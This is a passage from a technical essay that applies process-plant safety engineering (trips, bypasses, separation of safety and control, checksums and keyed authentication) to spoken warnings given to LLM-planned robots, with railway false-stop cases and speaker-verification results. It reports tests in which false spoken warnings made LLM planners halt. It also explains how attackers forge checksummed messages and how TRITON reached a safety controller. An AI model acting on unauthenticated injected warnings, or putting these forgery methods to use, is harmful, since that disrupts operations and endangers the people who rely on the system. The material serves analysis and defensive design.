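The drawback is false trips. If a technician knocks a wire loose, the plant shuts down. The design also doesn't make every failure safe. A valve that has seized open will stay open however hard the spring pushes. This is why Marszal dislikes the phrase "fail safe", which describes only what happens when the power fails.

Some plants cannot accept a false trip, because the sudden stop would be dangerous or very destructive. They can use energise-to-trip, in which the safety system has to send power to act. A loose wire then goes unnoticed until somebody needs the trip, at which point, in the words of the Kenexis episode on the subject, "Your plant blows up." The 2016 edition therefore requires the plant to detect a lost supply or a broken circuit and raise an alarm. The usual method is to run a small current through the circuit continuously, enough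 to show that the circuit is complete but too little to move the valve. The older edition also required a backup power supply, but the 2016 edition only suggests one in a note, which Marszal counts as a rare case of a standard getting easier.

By this classification, a spoken warning is energise-to-trip without the trickle current. Nothing happens unless the words arrive, and the planner receives the same empty transcript whether the room is safe or the microphone is unplugged.

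### What may pass from the controller to the safety system

Operators need to see what the safety system is doing, and this is easiest on the screens they already use, so the safety system sends its status to the process controller. According to Control Global, in most cases the controller may only read from the safety system, so it cannot raise the trip point to 15 bar or set the logic solver to ignore a transmitter.

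The exceptions are resets and bypasses. A reset puts the safety system back in service after a trip. Under both editions, the process normally stays in its safe state until somebody performs the reset. Without that rule, the feed would reopen once the vessel's pressure fell below 14 bar, and the same sequence could start again with the cause unrepaired.

Operators must also be able to stop the process by hand without relying on the logic solver. The older edition gives an emergency push button as its example and lets a plant depart from the rule only if its safety specification says so. The 2016 edition keeps the requirement. (Kenexis traces it, by a second-hand story, to a malfunctioning toilet.)

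A bypass is riskier than a reset because it switches off a trip, or one of the trip's sensors, while the plant keeps running. Technicians need bypasses to test and repair equipment, but an accidental bypass looks like normal operation. In the Kenexis episode on communication, Marszal gives the example of a cosmic ray that flips one bit in the controller's memory. If that bit holds the bypass command, the link copies the command into the safety system, and the plant loses a trip that nobody asked to disable.

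Modern systems prevent this with a three-step exchange. The controller requests the bypass, the safety system sends the request back for confirmation, and the controller confirms it. The safety system changes nothing until it receives that confirmation. A single flipped bit cannot complete the exchange, though an intruder who had taken over the operator's screen presumably could.

Older plants use a physical switch that must be on before any bypass will work. Marszal has seen plants where somebody turned it on during commissioning in the 1980s and nobody ever turned it off. Derbyshire reports that the 2016 edition requires a plant to set a maximum time for each bypass and provide other protection while the bypass is active. According to another Kenexis episode, some plants also put the bypass screen in the shift supervisor's office so that nobody can disable a trip without the supervisor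 knowing.

A bypass works best when it doesn't rely on an operator's memory. For example, a low-flow trip prevents a pump from starting, because there is no flow until the pump runs. Operators used to bypass the trip, start the pump and then restore the trip, but if they were distracted they could forget the last step. A better design suspends the trip automatically at start-up, rearms it once flow is established, and stops the pump if that takes longer than, say, 30 seconds.

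"One-way" is a slight exaggeration, because the controller can request a small number of changes, which the safety system makes only if its fixed rules allow them.

### How separate is separate enough?

The 2016 edition requires the safety instrumented system (SIS) to be separate and independent "to the extent that the safety integrity of the SIS is not compromised". Marszal, who helped write the standard, calls this qualification backpedalling. The older edition has a similar one. Both editions require separation only if the plant does not intend to build its process controller to the safety standard. Marszal thinks building the controller to that standard generally makes a plant impossible to run, because every change to a set point would need formal approval.

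Under a more usable test from Control Global, one system must stay fully functional when the other collapses completely. A plant that fails this test has to manage the two together as a safety system. The vessel passes if the 14-bar trip still works after someone switches off the process controller. A robot fails if its only response to "stop" comes from its planner, because a frozen planner can't respond.

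The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate?* (2017), guidance from an industry group for functional safety, gives five reasons for keeping the systems apart:

1. Fewer failures affect both systems at once.
2. Engineers stay free to change, maintain and test the process controller.
3. Assessors can check the safety system more easily.
4. The safety system is easier to secure, so changes to the controller's functions or data do not affect it.
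5. The plant needs less analysis to show that both systems are sound.

Three of these reasons are about saving work. If the two systems run on separate hardware, an engineer can rewrite the control program without having to prove again that the trip works. This seems to me the most neglected argument for separating a robot's stop from its planner, and it matters because a developer may want to replace the model several times a year.

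The Association also describes four ways to arrange the two logic solvers. It identifies some of the losses in the table, and the rest follow from the wiring.

| Arrangement | What the systems share | What the plant gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Air-gapped | Nothing; often they even have different suppliers | A live view of the safety system on the controller's screens |
| Interfaced | A simple data link, typically one that cannot carry traffic onward to other networks | The complete gap, since a bad value can now cross |
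| Integrated | A network, and sometimes the engineering workstation | Some security, and some of the difference in equipment, tools and staff |
| Common | The logic solver, perhaps down to the same processor | Physical separation and a security zone of its own |

In 2017 the Association found that integrated systems were increasingly common but shared logic solvers were still rare. It describes air-gapping as a legacy concept. The newer arrangements have some advantages. An operator who relies on an air gap more or less assumes that two suppliers will make different mistakes. The maker of an integrated system has to address the risk of shared mistakes explicitly, usually by building the controller and the safety trip from different hardware and software, and an outside body certifies the result. The safety devices also check every message themselves, so the shared network does not have to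 be trustworthy.

A certificate for the equipment does not cover a technician who maintains both the controller and the safety trip. The Association recommends separate documents and test procedures for the two systems, and preferably separate teams. It thinks a shared logic solver may have advantages in some circumstances, but Marszal sees virtually no reason to build one.

### What an operator's response is worth

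Before a plant decides how good its safety system must be, it gives credit to its other defences. The credit is a risk reduction factor, the number by which a defence divides the rate of accidents:

risk reduction factor = 1 / P(the defence fails when needed)

A plant can claim a risk reduction factor of at most 10 for an alarm that runs through the process controller. A factor of 10 means that the operator's response may fail one time in ten. The Kenexis episode on these limits takes the figure from the 2016 edition of the safety standard. The older edition said "below 10", but companies were already using 10. To claim more, a plant has to build the alarm to the safety standard, as HSE's guidance also requires. Under the older edition, if an alarm reports a fault in the safety system and an operator must act on it to keep the process safe, it counts as part of the safety system and must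 be independent of the controller, however small the claimed risk reduction.

A plant can also count only a limited number of defences from the same controller. In the fired heater, the tubes can overheat and burst if the liquid stops flowing. The controller has an alarm for hot tubes, and it can also turn the flame down to a minimum when the flow is low. If a pump outside the controller caused the problem, the plant may count both defences, for a combined factor of 100. If the controller's own flow loop caused it, the plant may count only one, which would probably have to be the alarm, since the flame reduction relies on the same flow sensor as the failed loop.

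Marszal supports this limit with fault trees. Two defences that share only the controller's processor can together reach a factor of 100, but no such arrangement reaches 1,000. Marszal's figure is higher than the factor of 10 that Chemical Processing calculated for the whole controller because it requires the two defences to have separate sensors, input cards, output cards and final devices. Many real defences would not meet that requirement.

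The standard is just as cautious about the controller as a cause of accidents. A plant may not assume that its controller has dangerous failures less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, and most companies round this to once in ten years. Suppose the company will accept one burst tube in 10,000 years (an invented target). If the controller fails once in ten years and the operator stops nine in ten of those failures from becoming accidents, a tube will burst once in 100 years. The safety system has to reduce that rate by the remaining factor of 100.

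The operator's 10 is also conditional. The defence must address the particular hazard, be independent of its cause, and be open to testing and audit. The plant must protect it from tampering and control any changes to it. An alarm therefore needs a signal that does not depend on the failed equipment, a clear procedure for responding, and enough time to carry it out. An alarm deserves no credit if the operator has five minutes to close a valve that is ten minutes' walk away.

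### Is the planner more like the operator or the safety logic?

A planner that hears a warning has a job much closer to the operator's than to the logic solver's. The logic solver compares a number with a limit, while the planner has to weigh a report in words against the camera image and choose between stopping, alerting someone and carrying on. If this comparison is right, a factor of 10 is a reasonable ceiling for the planner as well.

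The planners that Steinberg and Gal tested would mostly fall short of it. At the rates they measured, a planner that cannot tell true warnings from false ones would miss about a third of real emergencies with no defence in its prompt, which is a factor of about 3. With the prompt that waits for three consistent signals, it would miss about nine in ten, and the factor falls to 1.1. That is barely better than having no warning at all. (Counting alerts as responses would raise both numbers.)

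One result does meet the threshold. Gemini stopped in 98.3% of trials when it received three different warnings, which corresponds to a risk reduction factor of nearly 60. However, all of those warnings were false. A plant with an alarm like that would miss few hazards, but false alarms would shut it down so often that it would hardly ever run.

The comparison fails on independence because the planner that hears the alarm is also the robot's controller. If it misreads the scene and swings an arm toward somebody's hand, the shout of "stop" goes to the same model that made the mistake. In the heater example, the flame reduction probably deserved no credit as a safeguard because it shared one sensor with the failed loop. Here the mistake and the response to the warning share the entire decision-maker, so I would give the planner no credit. A little credit might be defensible for a hazard the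 planner did not cause, such as a rack of shelves starting to lean.

A control-room alarm also differs from a shouted warning that a robot might hear, because it comes from a known instrument at a limit that engineers chose beforehand. The closest plant equivalent to the shout may be a refinery that relied on a telephone call to stop a pump. Kenexis calls that story "jaw-dropping", although the person who answered could at least ask who was calling.

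### When an attacker reaches the safety system

Accidental failures are only part of the problem, because an attacker can arrange for several defences to fail together. The 2016 edition made a security risk assessment mandatory. Marszal goes through its contents in the Kenexis episode on the clause. The plant must describe:

- the devices that the assessment covers
- the threats that could exploit their weaknesses
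- the possible consequences, and how likely they are
- the risks at each phase, from design to maintenance
- any further risk reduction the plant needs
- the measures it has taken against the threats

The new edition asks plants to identify threats, and clause 11.2.12, cited in Control Global's *Secure the SIS*, also requires the design to provide the "necessary resilience" against the risks found in the assessment. Derbyshire's complaint that the edition doesn't follow threat identification through to the later stages of a project is therefore not quite fair. The complaint is stronger when applied to practical help. The standard refers engineers to three other documents, which, as *Addressing the Security Requirements in Functional Safety Standard IEC 61511-1:2016* points out, run to 479 pages without giving concise guidance.

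Marszal has co-written a book on a shorter method. Engineers go through the accident scenarios in the plant's existing hazard study and check whether an attacker could use a network both to cause the first failure and to disable every safeguard. An attacker couldn't disable a spring-loaded relief valve this way, because no message can hold it shut. Where an attacker could do both, the plant should add a safeguard that can't be disabled over a network or strengthen its security.

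He also argues that attacking the safety system alone generally achieves nothing, since an explosion also requires a process upset. That is right for explosions, but an attacker who only wants to halt production needs only a false trip, just as false warnings are enough to halt a robot.

The 2017 TRITON attack reached a safety system through the engineering workstation. In the Kenexis episode on workstations, Marszal describes what appears to be the same attack, although he places it in the early 2020s, somewhere in the Middle East. Malware on the workstation monitored the traffic between that computer and a triple-redundant safety PLC, then inserted itself between the two and added its own code to a program being sent to the PLC. However well a plant separates its safety controller from its process controller, the safety controller still receives its programs from the workstation, so anyone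 who controls the workstation has a route to the trips.

The plant tripped because the safety controllers' redundant processors compared the program they were running and the comparison failed. Some of the controllers then went to their safe state and shut the process down. FireEye judged that the intruders had not intended the shutdown and were still working towards causing physical damage. In process terms it was a false trip, since no pressure or temperature had crossed a limit, but it led the owner to investigate.

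Marszal warns that a general-purpose device might not have such checks. Even where they exist, they detect inconsistencies in the code but don't verify who sent it, and more careful intruders might have avoided the mismatch.

The 2003 edition of the standard already addressed this route, warning that a plant might have to disconnect the workstation during normal operation, and the 2016 edition repeats the warning. Some certified safety controllers may stay connected if the maker's safety manual permits it. For other equipment, Marszal says the plant should retest every trip after each connection, with the workstation unplugged. He says people disregard even the basic rule "all the time".

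## What makes a trip signal authentic, and what happens when nothing does?

Authentication means checking that a message comes from the source it names and that nobody has altered or replayed it. Most trip signals are unauthenticated, even though they can shut down a refinery, and plants have run this way for decades. When the transmitter on the pressure vessel reports 14 bar, the logic solver closes the valve, usually without cryptographic proof that the reading came from that transmitter.

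A logic solver may accept a trip signal as authentic because it arrives over a cable that outsiders can't reach, or because it passes the checks of a safety protocol that catches accidental errors on an ordinary network. Only the newest designs use a secret key.

### The cable as a credential

The oldest arrangement is a pair of wires from the transmitter to the logic solver. The transmitter sets the current according to the pressure, and the logic solver converts whatever current it receives into a pressure reading. Nothing in the current identifies the instrument, so someone who swapped in a different current source could hold the reading at 10 bar regardless of the actual pressure.

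The plant treats a trip signal as authentic because it arrives on the right cable, so anyone who can reach the cable can forge the signal. To do that, an attacker has to get past the fence and into a locked cabinet without being noticed. This is cruder than a password, but it forces the attacker to come to the site and work on one signal at a time. Hiding a real hazard also takes more care than causing a false trip, because cutting a wire stops most plants.

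In plants that moved from single wires to networks, engineers apply the same idea by isolating the automation network and strictly limiting who can reach it. *PROFINET Security*, by Walz, Niemann and colleagues, calls this cell protection. PROFINET is an industrial form of Ethernet. Its classical form has no built-in cryptography, so its security depends mostly on this isolation.

### One safety message on an untrusted network

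A black channel is an ordinary network that carries safety messages but isn't relied on for safety. Instead, the safety devices at each end check every message. In a lecture on industrial controllers, Walter (2025), an engineer at Siemens, gives PROFINET, a controller's internal bus and Wi-Fi as examples. PROFIsafe, a safety protocol that runs over such channels, requires the receiver to detect every transmission error, whatever the network did to cause it.

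"Every" here allows for a very small rate of undetected errors. A SIL 3 safety function that works continuously must fail dangerously less than once in 10⁷ hours, or roughly 1,000 years. Walter allots communication a hundredth of that allowance, 10⁻⁹ per hour, or one undetected error in about 114,000 years.

Suppose the vessel's transmitter sends its reading as a PROFIsafe message. The message and the rules around it have six parts.

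| Part | What it is | Fault it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The pressure reading | None by itself |
| Status byte | Yes-or-no flags from the transmitter | A faulty device, or trouble with earlier messages |
| Sequence monitoring | A changing number that both ends calculate | A lost, repeated or outdated message |
| Connection identifier | The addresses of sender and receiver | A message that reached the wrong device |
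| Checksum | Three or four bytes calculated from the rest | Flipped bits |
| Watchdog timer | A clock in the receiver | Silence or delay |

*PROFIsafe the solution*, published by PROFIBUS & PROFINET International, which maintains the protocol, describes two message formats. Short messages carry up to 12 bytes of data with a three-byte checksum and suit the fast on-off signals of a factory. Long messages carry up to 123 bytes with a four-byte checksum and suit measured values such as pressure. ABB's manual for a motor drive's safety module lists status flags for a device fault, a checksum error and a time-out. Another flag shows that the device has switched to fail-safe values, which replace the real data when something is wrong.

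A checksum works roughly like the remainder in a division. Let 1,400 stand for 14.00 bar, and let both ends agree to divide by 97. The remainder is 42, so the transmitter sends 1,400 and 42. If noise turns the reading into 1,000, the receiver gets a remainder of 30, which doesn't match, and rejects the message. PROFIsafe uses a cyclic redundancy check, or CRC, which divides polynomials because hardware can do that quickly. A well-chosen CRC of r bits catches every single flipped bit and every burst of errors up to r bits long. If noise scrambles the message completely, then

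P(the receiver accepts it) ≈ 2⁻ʳ

which is one in 17 million for three bytes and one in 4.3 billion for four. Walter warns that complete scrambling is not always the worst case. With some polynomials, moderate noise gets more errors past the check, so engineers have to test a checksum at every noise level and every message length they intend to use.

A checksum over the data alone can't show that an intact message is an hour old or was meant for a different vessel. PROFIsafe therefore includes in the checksum calculation a number that it never transmits. The sender uses its own copy of the number, and the receiver uses the value it expects next. If the message is outdated or misdirected, the two values differ and the checksum fails.

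Plain addresses and counters would not be good enough for this, as Walter shows with an example of two receivers and a 16-bit checksum. Suppose a message reaches the wrong receiver with some of its bits flipped. The two fixed addresses always differ by the same pattern, and for some pairs of addresses a common bit error cancels that difference. Bad messages then pass more often than the one in 65,536 that the formula predicts. PROFIsafe avoids this by replacing the address and counter in the calculation with one pseudo-random monitoring number, so that no likely error keeps cancelling the difference.

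The transmitter sends its reading repeatedly, even if the pressure hasn't changed, and the watchdog puts the receiver in its safe state if no good message arrives in time. A simple timer can miss a growing delay, though. Suppose it allows 15 milliseconds between messages, and the transmitter sends one every 10 milliseconds. If each message takes one millisecond longer to arrive than the one before, they arrive 11 milliseconds apart and the timer never runs out. After 1,000 messages, the receiver is acting on a pressure reading that is a second old. To prevent this, the transmitter waits for an acknowledgement of each message before it sends the next, so a new message cannot be older than the receiver's last acknowledgement.

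How strict the check is depends on the monitoring time set for it. Lenze's *Safety engineering*, a manual for another drive, allows anything from 110 milliseconds to more than 65 seconds.

### Why a checksum stops accidents and not attackers

An attacker who wants the vessel to look healthy can replace 1,400 with 1,000, divide by 97, and send 1,000 with the correct remainder of 30, which passes the receiver's check. Random noise would hardly ever pass, because it changes the message without recalculating the remainder. Lotto, Brighente and Conti (2024) point out in *ACRIC* that, in industrial protocols generally, anyone able to change a message can also recalculate its checksum. The one-in-4.3-billion chance of passing the check applies to random damage, whereas an attacker who knows the rule is almost certain to succeed.

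In 2009 two researchers showed that an attacker could change PROFIsafe's safety data without any of the protocol's safety measures detecting it, and they recommended adding separate security modules. The protocol has since changed, and the monitoring number may make forgery harder, but that number is meant to make accidental errors look random, not to keep a secret.

Walter lists timeliness, authenticity and data integrity as the three things a safety protocol must protect. "Authenticity" here means that the message came over the right connection, so a forged message with the right address would count as authentic. A data sheet may therefore truthfully state that a device checks authenticity even if the device has no defence against forged messages.

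### What a secret key adds

A message authentication code is a checksum with a secret key in the recipe. Without the key, a forger can only guess. Doebbert, Merli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Security of IO-Link Wireless Communication in the Safety Domain*, worked out the odds for a radio link between sensors and controllers whose specification then contained no security measures at all. They assume that the controller stops accepting messages from a device after three failed attempts. For a code of t bits,

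P(forgery) ≈ 3 ÷ 2ᵗ

A forger has a seven in ten billion chance of success against a four-byte keyed code. With two bytes the chance is about one in 22,000, which exceeds the limit of one in 100,000 per minute in the American guidance they use. PROFIsafe's longer checksum is also four bytes, but a knowledgeable forger succeeds nearly every time because it has no key, so the key matters much more than the length.

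Adding such a code to a working plant is hard. Lotto and colleagues point out that older devices are built for messages of a fixed length at fixed times, so an extra field can break communication with any device that hasn't been upgraded. Replacing them all at once is rarely possible, and putting an encryption box in front of each one is expensive. They propose putting a keyed value in the existing checksum field, which keeps the message the same length and adds about four microseconds. Because the field is short, an attacker could try to guess the value, so Lotto and colleagues suggest raising an alert after a set number of rejected messages.

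PROFINET's designers have instead added security to the network itself, in three classes that Walz and colleagues describe. Class 1 lets manufacturers sign the files that describe their devices and tightens the configuration settings, but it adds no cryptography to the traffic. In Class 2, two devices must prove their identities with certificates before they connect, and a keyed code then protects their messages from alteration. Class 3 also encrypts the real-time data and the alarms. For a trip, Class 2 provides most of the benefit, because a stranger who can only read the vessel's pressure does little harm.

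Renewing the keys is awkward because a plant connection may run for years without a break, while a single key is good for only a limited number of messages. Office software can pause briefly to agree on a new key, but a PROFINET link cannot, because the interruption might trip the plant. The designers therefore have both ends prepare the new key while still using the old one, and switch only after the second device confirms it is ready.

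In 2023 Walz and colleagues reported that no implementation of this technology was publicly available. By 2026 it had moved into testing. PROFIBUS & PROFINET International's *Security* describes a new design guideline for plants, trial test software that manufacturers cannot yet use for certification, and a field test among suppliers to the process industries, with results due by the end of 2026. The organisation does not say how many plants or devices use the technology, but its emphasis on trials suggests that few do. Other networks may be further ahead or behind. *Comparative Analysis of Threat Assumptions in Field Level Protocol Security* (Peters, Gkoktsis and colleagues, 2025) compares PROFINET with two rivals, OPC UA FX and EtherCAT, and reports significant differences in which attacks each assumes and how ready it is for them.

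A key proves where a message came from, but the message can still be wrong. If the liquid has plugged the transmitter's connection to the vessel, the transmitter will send a false reading with a valid code. Doebbert and colleagues note that a code also cannot stop an attacker who has stolen the key or who controls a device through a back door. The TRITON intruders worked from the engineering workstation, so they might well have had valid credentials anyway.

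### How encryption can upset the safety calculation

Encryption can invalidate the calculation behind the safety protocol, which assumes that noise flips each bit independently and with the same probability. Under that assumption, most damaged messages on a reasonably quiet line contain only one or two wrong bits, and a good checksum detects all of those errors.

With some ciphers, one flipped bit in the encrypted message turns a whole block of it into nonsense when the receiver decrypts it. The checksum now faces completely scrambled data. Its guarantees about small errors no longer help, and only the 2⁻ʳ is left. Under Walter's limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, a three-byte checksum could then tolerate one scrambled message in about 60 hours, and a four-byte checksum about four per hour:

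10⁻⁹ × 2²⁴ ≈ 0.017 per hour, and 10⁻⁹ × 2³² ≈ 4.3 per hour

A radio link in a noisy factory could easily exceed the first figure. Doebbert and colleagues warn that the message may become secure while nobody can still guarantee the risk reduction that its safety integrity level requires. They conclude that a safety protocol has to work even when each bit is as likely to be wrong as right.

Some ciphers avoid this problem by leaving a single flipped bit as a single flipped bit, which preserves the original calculation. A security layer that checks a keyed code before decrypting should also discard nearly all the damaged messages. But that layer belongs to the black channel, which the safety case is not supposed to depend on, and an assessor who gave it credit would have to assess it. Doebbert and colleagues see a case for keeping safety and security separate so that the existing safety calculations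 remain valid.

### A key does not prevent every false stop

Doebbert and colleagues rate jamming, flooding and replay attacks on their radio link as having no impact on safety, because the receiver goes to a safe state when good messages stop arriving. The attacks do reduce availability, and they expect attackers who want to disrupt a plant to choose them because they are easier than forgery. Their three-attempt limit can also reduce availability, since a few bad codes sent in a device's name could be enough to shut out the real device.

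Whether a key prevents false stops therefore depends on how the stop works.

| How the stop works | Forger without the key | Jammer |
|---|---|---|
| The machine stops when good messages cease | Cannot hide a hazard | Causes a false stop |
| The machine stops when a stop message arrives | Cannot cause a false stop | Can block a real stop |

The vessel belongs in the top row, so a key would protect it mainly against hidden hazards. Shouted warnings and the emergency radio signals that railways use belong in the bottom row, where a key would do the most to prevent false stops and the lack of one does the most harm. Three railways have learned this, two of them after false signals stopped trains.

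### Poland: a stop signal that anyone could send

Polish trains have an emergency function called radio-stop, which applies their brakes when they receive a particular radio signal. The signal is unencrypted, using it requires no authentication, and instructions for it are public, according to the security website Niebezpiecznik, quoted in Notes from Poland (2023). On a Friday night in August 2023, somebody used radio-stop in the north-west and delayed more than 20 services. That Sunday, somebody used it three times in the north-east, and police arrested two men, one of them a police officer.

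The arrests did not end the disruption. On the Tuesday, Reuters (2023) reported, unauthorised signals stopped 25 trains in four regions.

Poles disagreed about what had happened. Niebezpiecznik called the incidents pranks and objected to the word "cyberattack", since nobody had needed to break into anything. A deputy interior minister suspected an attempt to destabilise the country before an election. The railway operator said passengers had been in no danger because radio-stop is separate from traffic control. Prosecutors, however, charged the two men with causing imminent danger to land traffic.

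The operator is right that a false stop signal could not change a route or turn a red light green. Process engineers aim for this separation, and it worked here, but the false signal still stopped the trains. Making a stop independent of the controller protects it from the controller's faults but doesn't restrict who can trigger it. The authorities responded with a criminal investigation, but removing two suspects didn't prevent anyone else from sending the signal.

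### United States: a brake command with a checksum

On long American freight trains, a device on the last wagon reports to the locomotive by radio. It replaced the caboose, the crew's wagon at the rear. The locomotive can also use the same link to signal the device to apply the brakes at the back of the train.

CISA's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)* (2025), an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency, reports that the link between devices at the two ends of a train relies on a checksum to build its messages and has only weak authentication. An attacker could therefore send their own brake command, which might stop the train suddenly or cause the brakes to fail. Brake failure is worse than a false stop because the attacker would be using a safety function to create the hazard. CISA knew of no attack that had used the weakness. The advisory first appeared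 in July 2025, and updates through September added products from Wabtec, Siemens and DPS Electronics to the list of affected equipment.

According to SecurityWeek's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio*, somebody first reported the weakness to the Association of American Railroads in 2005. Neil Smith found it independently in 2012, as did Eric Reuter in 2018. Smith says the association would not accept a laboratory test and wanted real-world proof, which was hard to provide without endangering a train. Under a similar rule, a process plant would not fix a relief valve with a known fault until after an explosion.

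Smith and CISA still differ on how easy the attack is. Smith says it would work from a long way off with equipment costing less than $500. A CISA official told SecurityWeek that an attacker would need physical access to rail lines, deep knowledge of the protocol and specialised equipment, which makes widespread use unlikely. Yet CISA rates the attack's complexity as low in its advisory. Smith and CISA could both be right, since an attack may be easy on one train but very hard to repeat across a continent.

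The association is pursuing a new protocol and new devices to replace the existing equipment. SecurityWeek reports that about 25,000 locomotive units and 45,000 rear units need upgrading. The work is expected to begin in 2026, 21 years after the first report. Fixing a stop channel is slow because both ends of every link must change together while trains keep running.

### Taiwan: an alarm from a cloned radio

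Taiwan High Speed Rail had checks on its radio system, but at 11:23 p.m. on 5 April 2026 its control centre received a general alarm that appeared to come from a maintenance department handheld radio. *高鐵通訊系統遭入侵釀列車急煞 檢方起訴男大生求刑2年* (吳, 2026), a Central News Agency report on the indictment, gives the prosecutors' account. A 23-year-old student had programmed a radio to pass as one of the company's own. The control centre's system automatically forwarded the alarm to trains near the sender, and the drivers of three passenger trains and one empty train made emergency stops by hand. The delays totalled 48 minutes.

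Services resumed after 20 minutes, once inspections had found nothing wrong. The delays to the four trains added up to 48 minutes, which The Next Web's *A student with a laptop and a radio stopped four high-speed trains* wrongly gives as the length of a disruption to the whole network.

According to the company's account in Taipei Times (2026), control-centre staff called the sender back and got contradictory answers before the sender broke off contact. The company then confirmed that all its own handheld radios were in place and working, and went to the police the next day. These checks were sensible and showed that the alarm was false, but they came after the trains had stopped.

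In plant terms this was an alarm, because people received it and applied the brakes. But it worked much like a trip, because the computer passed it on without assessing it and the procedure required the drivers to stop. A driver travelling at up to 300 kilometres an hour has neither the means nor the time to check an alarm about the line ahead. A human who receives an alarm can guard against false ones only with some evidence to weigh, and the same is true of a planner.

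Accounts differ on how the student obtained the codes. A later Taipei Times (2026) article reported that he had analysed the railway's signals himself, while the indictment says a friend gave him the radio and the codes. His lawyer has said he pressed the button by accident. Prosecutors say he acted out of curiosity about radio, and they are asking for two years in prison.

A legislator complained that he had got through seven layers of verification. If one set of copied codes satisfies all seven, they amount to a single layer. A process engineer would call this a common-cause failure. The Next Web reports that nobody had changed the system's cryptographic keys in 19 years, although the specialist outlets it cites seem to have inferred this from the circumstances.

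In *高鐵無線電遭盜接 鐵道局揪3缺失*, 李 (2026) reports that Taiwan's railway regulator found weaknesses in monitoring, the management of radio identities, and the custody of handsets, and describes the repairs. The high-speed rail company's system can now detect one identity registering in two places within a short time, a sign that somebody has cloned a radio. The company recalled every handset, issued new randomly chosen identities, protected them from being read, and tightened the rules for looking after the radios. It is also adding encrypted identity checks, and the regulator has asked it to consider stronger authentication.

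### When anyone can pull the brake

Each of these channels is meant to make trains safer, but a stranger can also use it to stop them easily. A fail-safe design that works more reliably also makes this disruption more reliable, as in Poland, where the brakes responded to a stop signal as designed.

Some stop controls are deliberately open to anyone. Anyone may press the emergency-stop button on a factory machine, and it should not require a password. This is acceptable because the button stops only one machine and the person pressing it is standing next to it. Neither limit applies to radio, because one transmitter can reach many trains and the sender may be elsewhere. Prosecutors say the Taiwanese student was on a bus.

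Requiring a valid key can also block real warnings. If a track worker's radio holds an expired key, the system will reject a real warning along with the false ones. Railways have good reason to tolerate some false stops, since a 48-minute delay is much less serious than a collision at high speed. That reasoning holds while false stops are rare accidents, but it weakens once somebody can cause them at will, because the delays add up and drivers who have repeatedly stopped for nothing may hesitate at the next warning.

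The Taiwanese repairs suggest a compromise. Detecting a cloned identity doesn't delay a genuine alarm, and checking the sender after the trains have stopped delays only the restart. A plant's reset rule similarly allows a trip without proof but requires a person to act before the restart. This approach limits the disruption from each false stop but not the number of false stops, so it also needs something that makes alarms hard to forge.

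A robot that halts for any voice works roughly like the Polish system. The signal is public, nothing checks who sent it, and one loudspeaker can halt every robot within earshot. Requiring a known voice would act as a kind of credential, but a recording can copy it, much as the student's radio copied a handset.

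## Can a spoken warning be authenticated before it reaches the planner?

Suppose somebody in a warehouse shouts "Stop, the motor's overheating!" The robot could doubt this warning, or an alarm from a machine, on four separate grounds:

- **Device:** a particular device, such as the building's fire panel, sent it.
- **Speaker:** a particular person, such as the foreman, spoke it.
- **Timing:** it is happening now, and is not a recording from last week.
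- **Hazard:** the motor really is overheating.

A transcript doesn't show who spoke, where they were or whether the speech was live. Speech-to-text software aims to produce the same words whoever says them, so it discards the voice, the direction of the sound and the echo of the room. A foreman, a stranger and a phone playing a recording all produce the same text. Any check, including the registered-voice rule, which had little effect as a prompt, has to use the sound before transcription or information from another channel. The planner can then receive the result as a label.

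| Check | Device | Speaker | Timing | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the transcript | No | No | No | No |
| Comparing the voice with a stored sample | No | Partly | No | No |
| Detecting synthetic or replayed speech | No | Excludes some imitations | Partly | No |
| Locating the sound with several microphones | No | No | Only with other evidence | No |
| Checking a signed digital message | Yes | No | Yes, if it carries a time or counter | No |

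### Comparing the voice with a stored sample

Speaker verification starts with a recording of the person, called the enrolment. A neural network turns the recording into a list of numbers, and is designed to give similar lists for two recordings of the same person. When somebody speaks later, the software makes a second list and accepts the speaker if its similarity to the first exceeds a threshold.

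A higher threshold rejects more impostors but also more genuine speakers. Researchers usually report the equal error rate (EER), the error rate at the threshold where both kinds of mistake are equally likely. At an EER of 5%, the software accepts one impostor in 20 and rejects one genuine speaker in 20.

*OpenSVBench* (Shangguan, Xu and Wang, 2026) cites a system with an equal error rate (EER) of 0.14% on the field's standard test, among the best published figures. It also reports tests of 18 public systems on short clips, where the average EER was 4.7% for three seconds of speech and 31.2% for half a second, about the length of a shouted "stop". On a Chinese collection, the half-second figure was 36.1%.

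It helps to turn these rates into evidence. If the EER is e, an acceptance multiplies the odds that the right person spoke by

(1 − e) ÷ e

which is about 700 for the standard test, 20 for three seconds and 2.2 for half a second. A factor of 2.2 is very little on which to restart a warehouse, or to refuse to stop one.

Results on real calls are similar. Gautam (2026), in *Benchmarking Speaker Embedders in the Sub-Second Regime for Real-Time Voice AI Agents*, inserted other people's speech into the silences of 400 customer calls and tested five models on clips of under a second. The best had an equal error rate (EER) of 28.7%. On live traffic the best EER was 30.6%, and one model that had done reasonably well in the first test performed no better than chance. Removing noise from the audio first, as a designer might in a noisy building, can increase the error. One noise remover raised it by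 two to five percentage points in the four usable models, probably because it smooths away the detail that distinguishes voices.

Gautam recommends a strict threshold, since a phone agent that rejects its real customer only has to ask again. But when someone's hand is under a robot arm, rejecting a genuine warning is worse than accepting a false one. Gautam also suggests combining the scores from several stretches of speech, which assumes that the speaker keeps talking.

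Verifying a speaker from a short clip shows some promise. *Beyond Short Segments* (2026) reports an equal error rate (EER) of 8.3% on one-second speech, less than half its baseline's, using an archive of stored voice features to compensate for what a short clip lacks. Fearful speech is harder to verify. In *InterBias-SV*, Kamel, Dutta and colleagues (2026) found an average EER of 8.3% when people enrolled and spoke in a neutral voice, and 25.6% when they enrolled in a neutral voice and then sounded fearful. The size of the gap is uncertain because the averages include some weak models and the researchers could not verify parts of their data's history. The increase itself is unsurprising, and real warnings would involve the same mismatch, because people enrol calmly and shout warnings when someone is about to be hurt.

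The planner would still need a separate check of who is speaking even if it received the sound instead of the transcript. *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs* (2026) tested language models that accept speech directly and found equal error rates typically above 20%, even on a standard set of recordings. A small language model came close to the accuracy of a dedicated voice model when it was also given that model's output.

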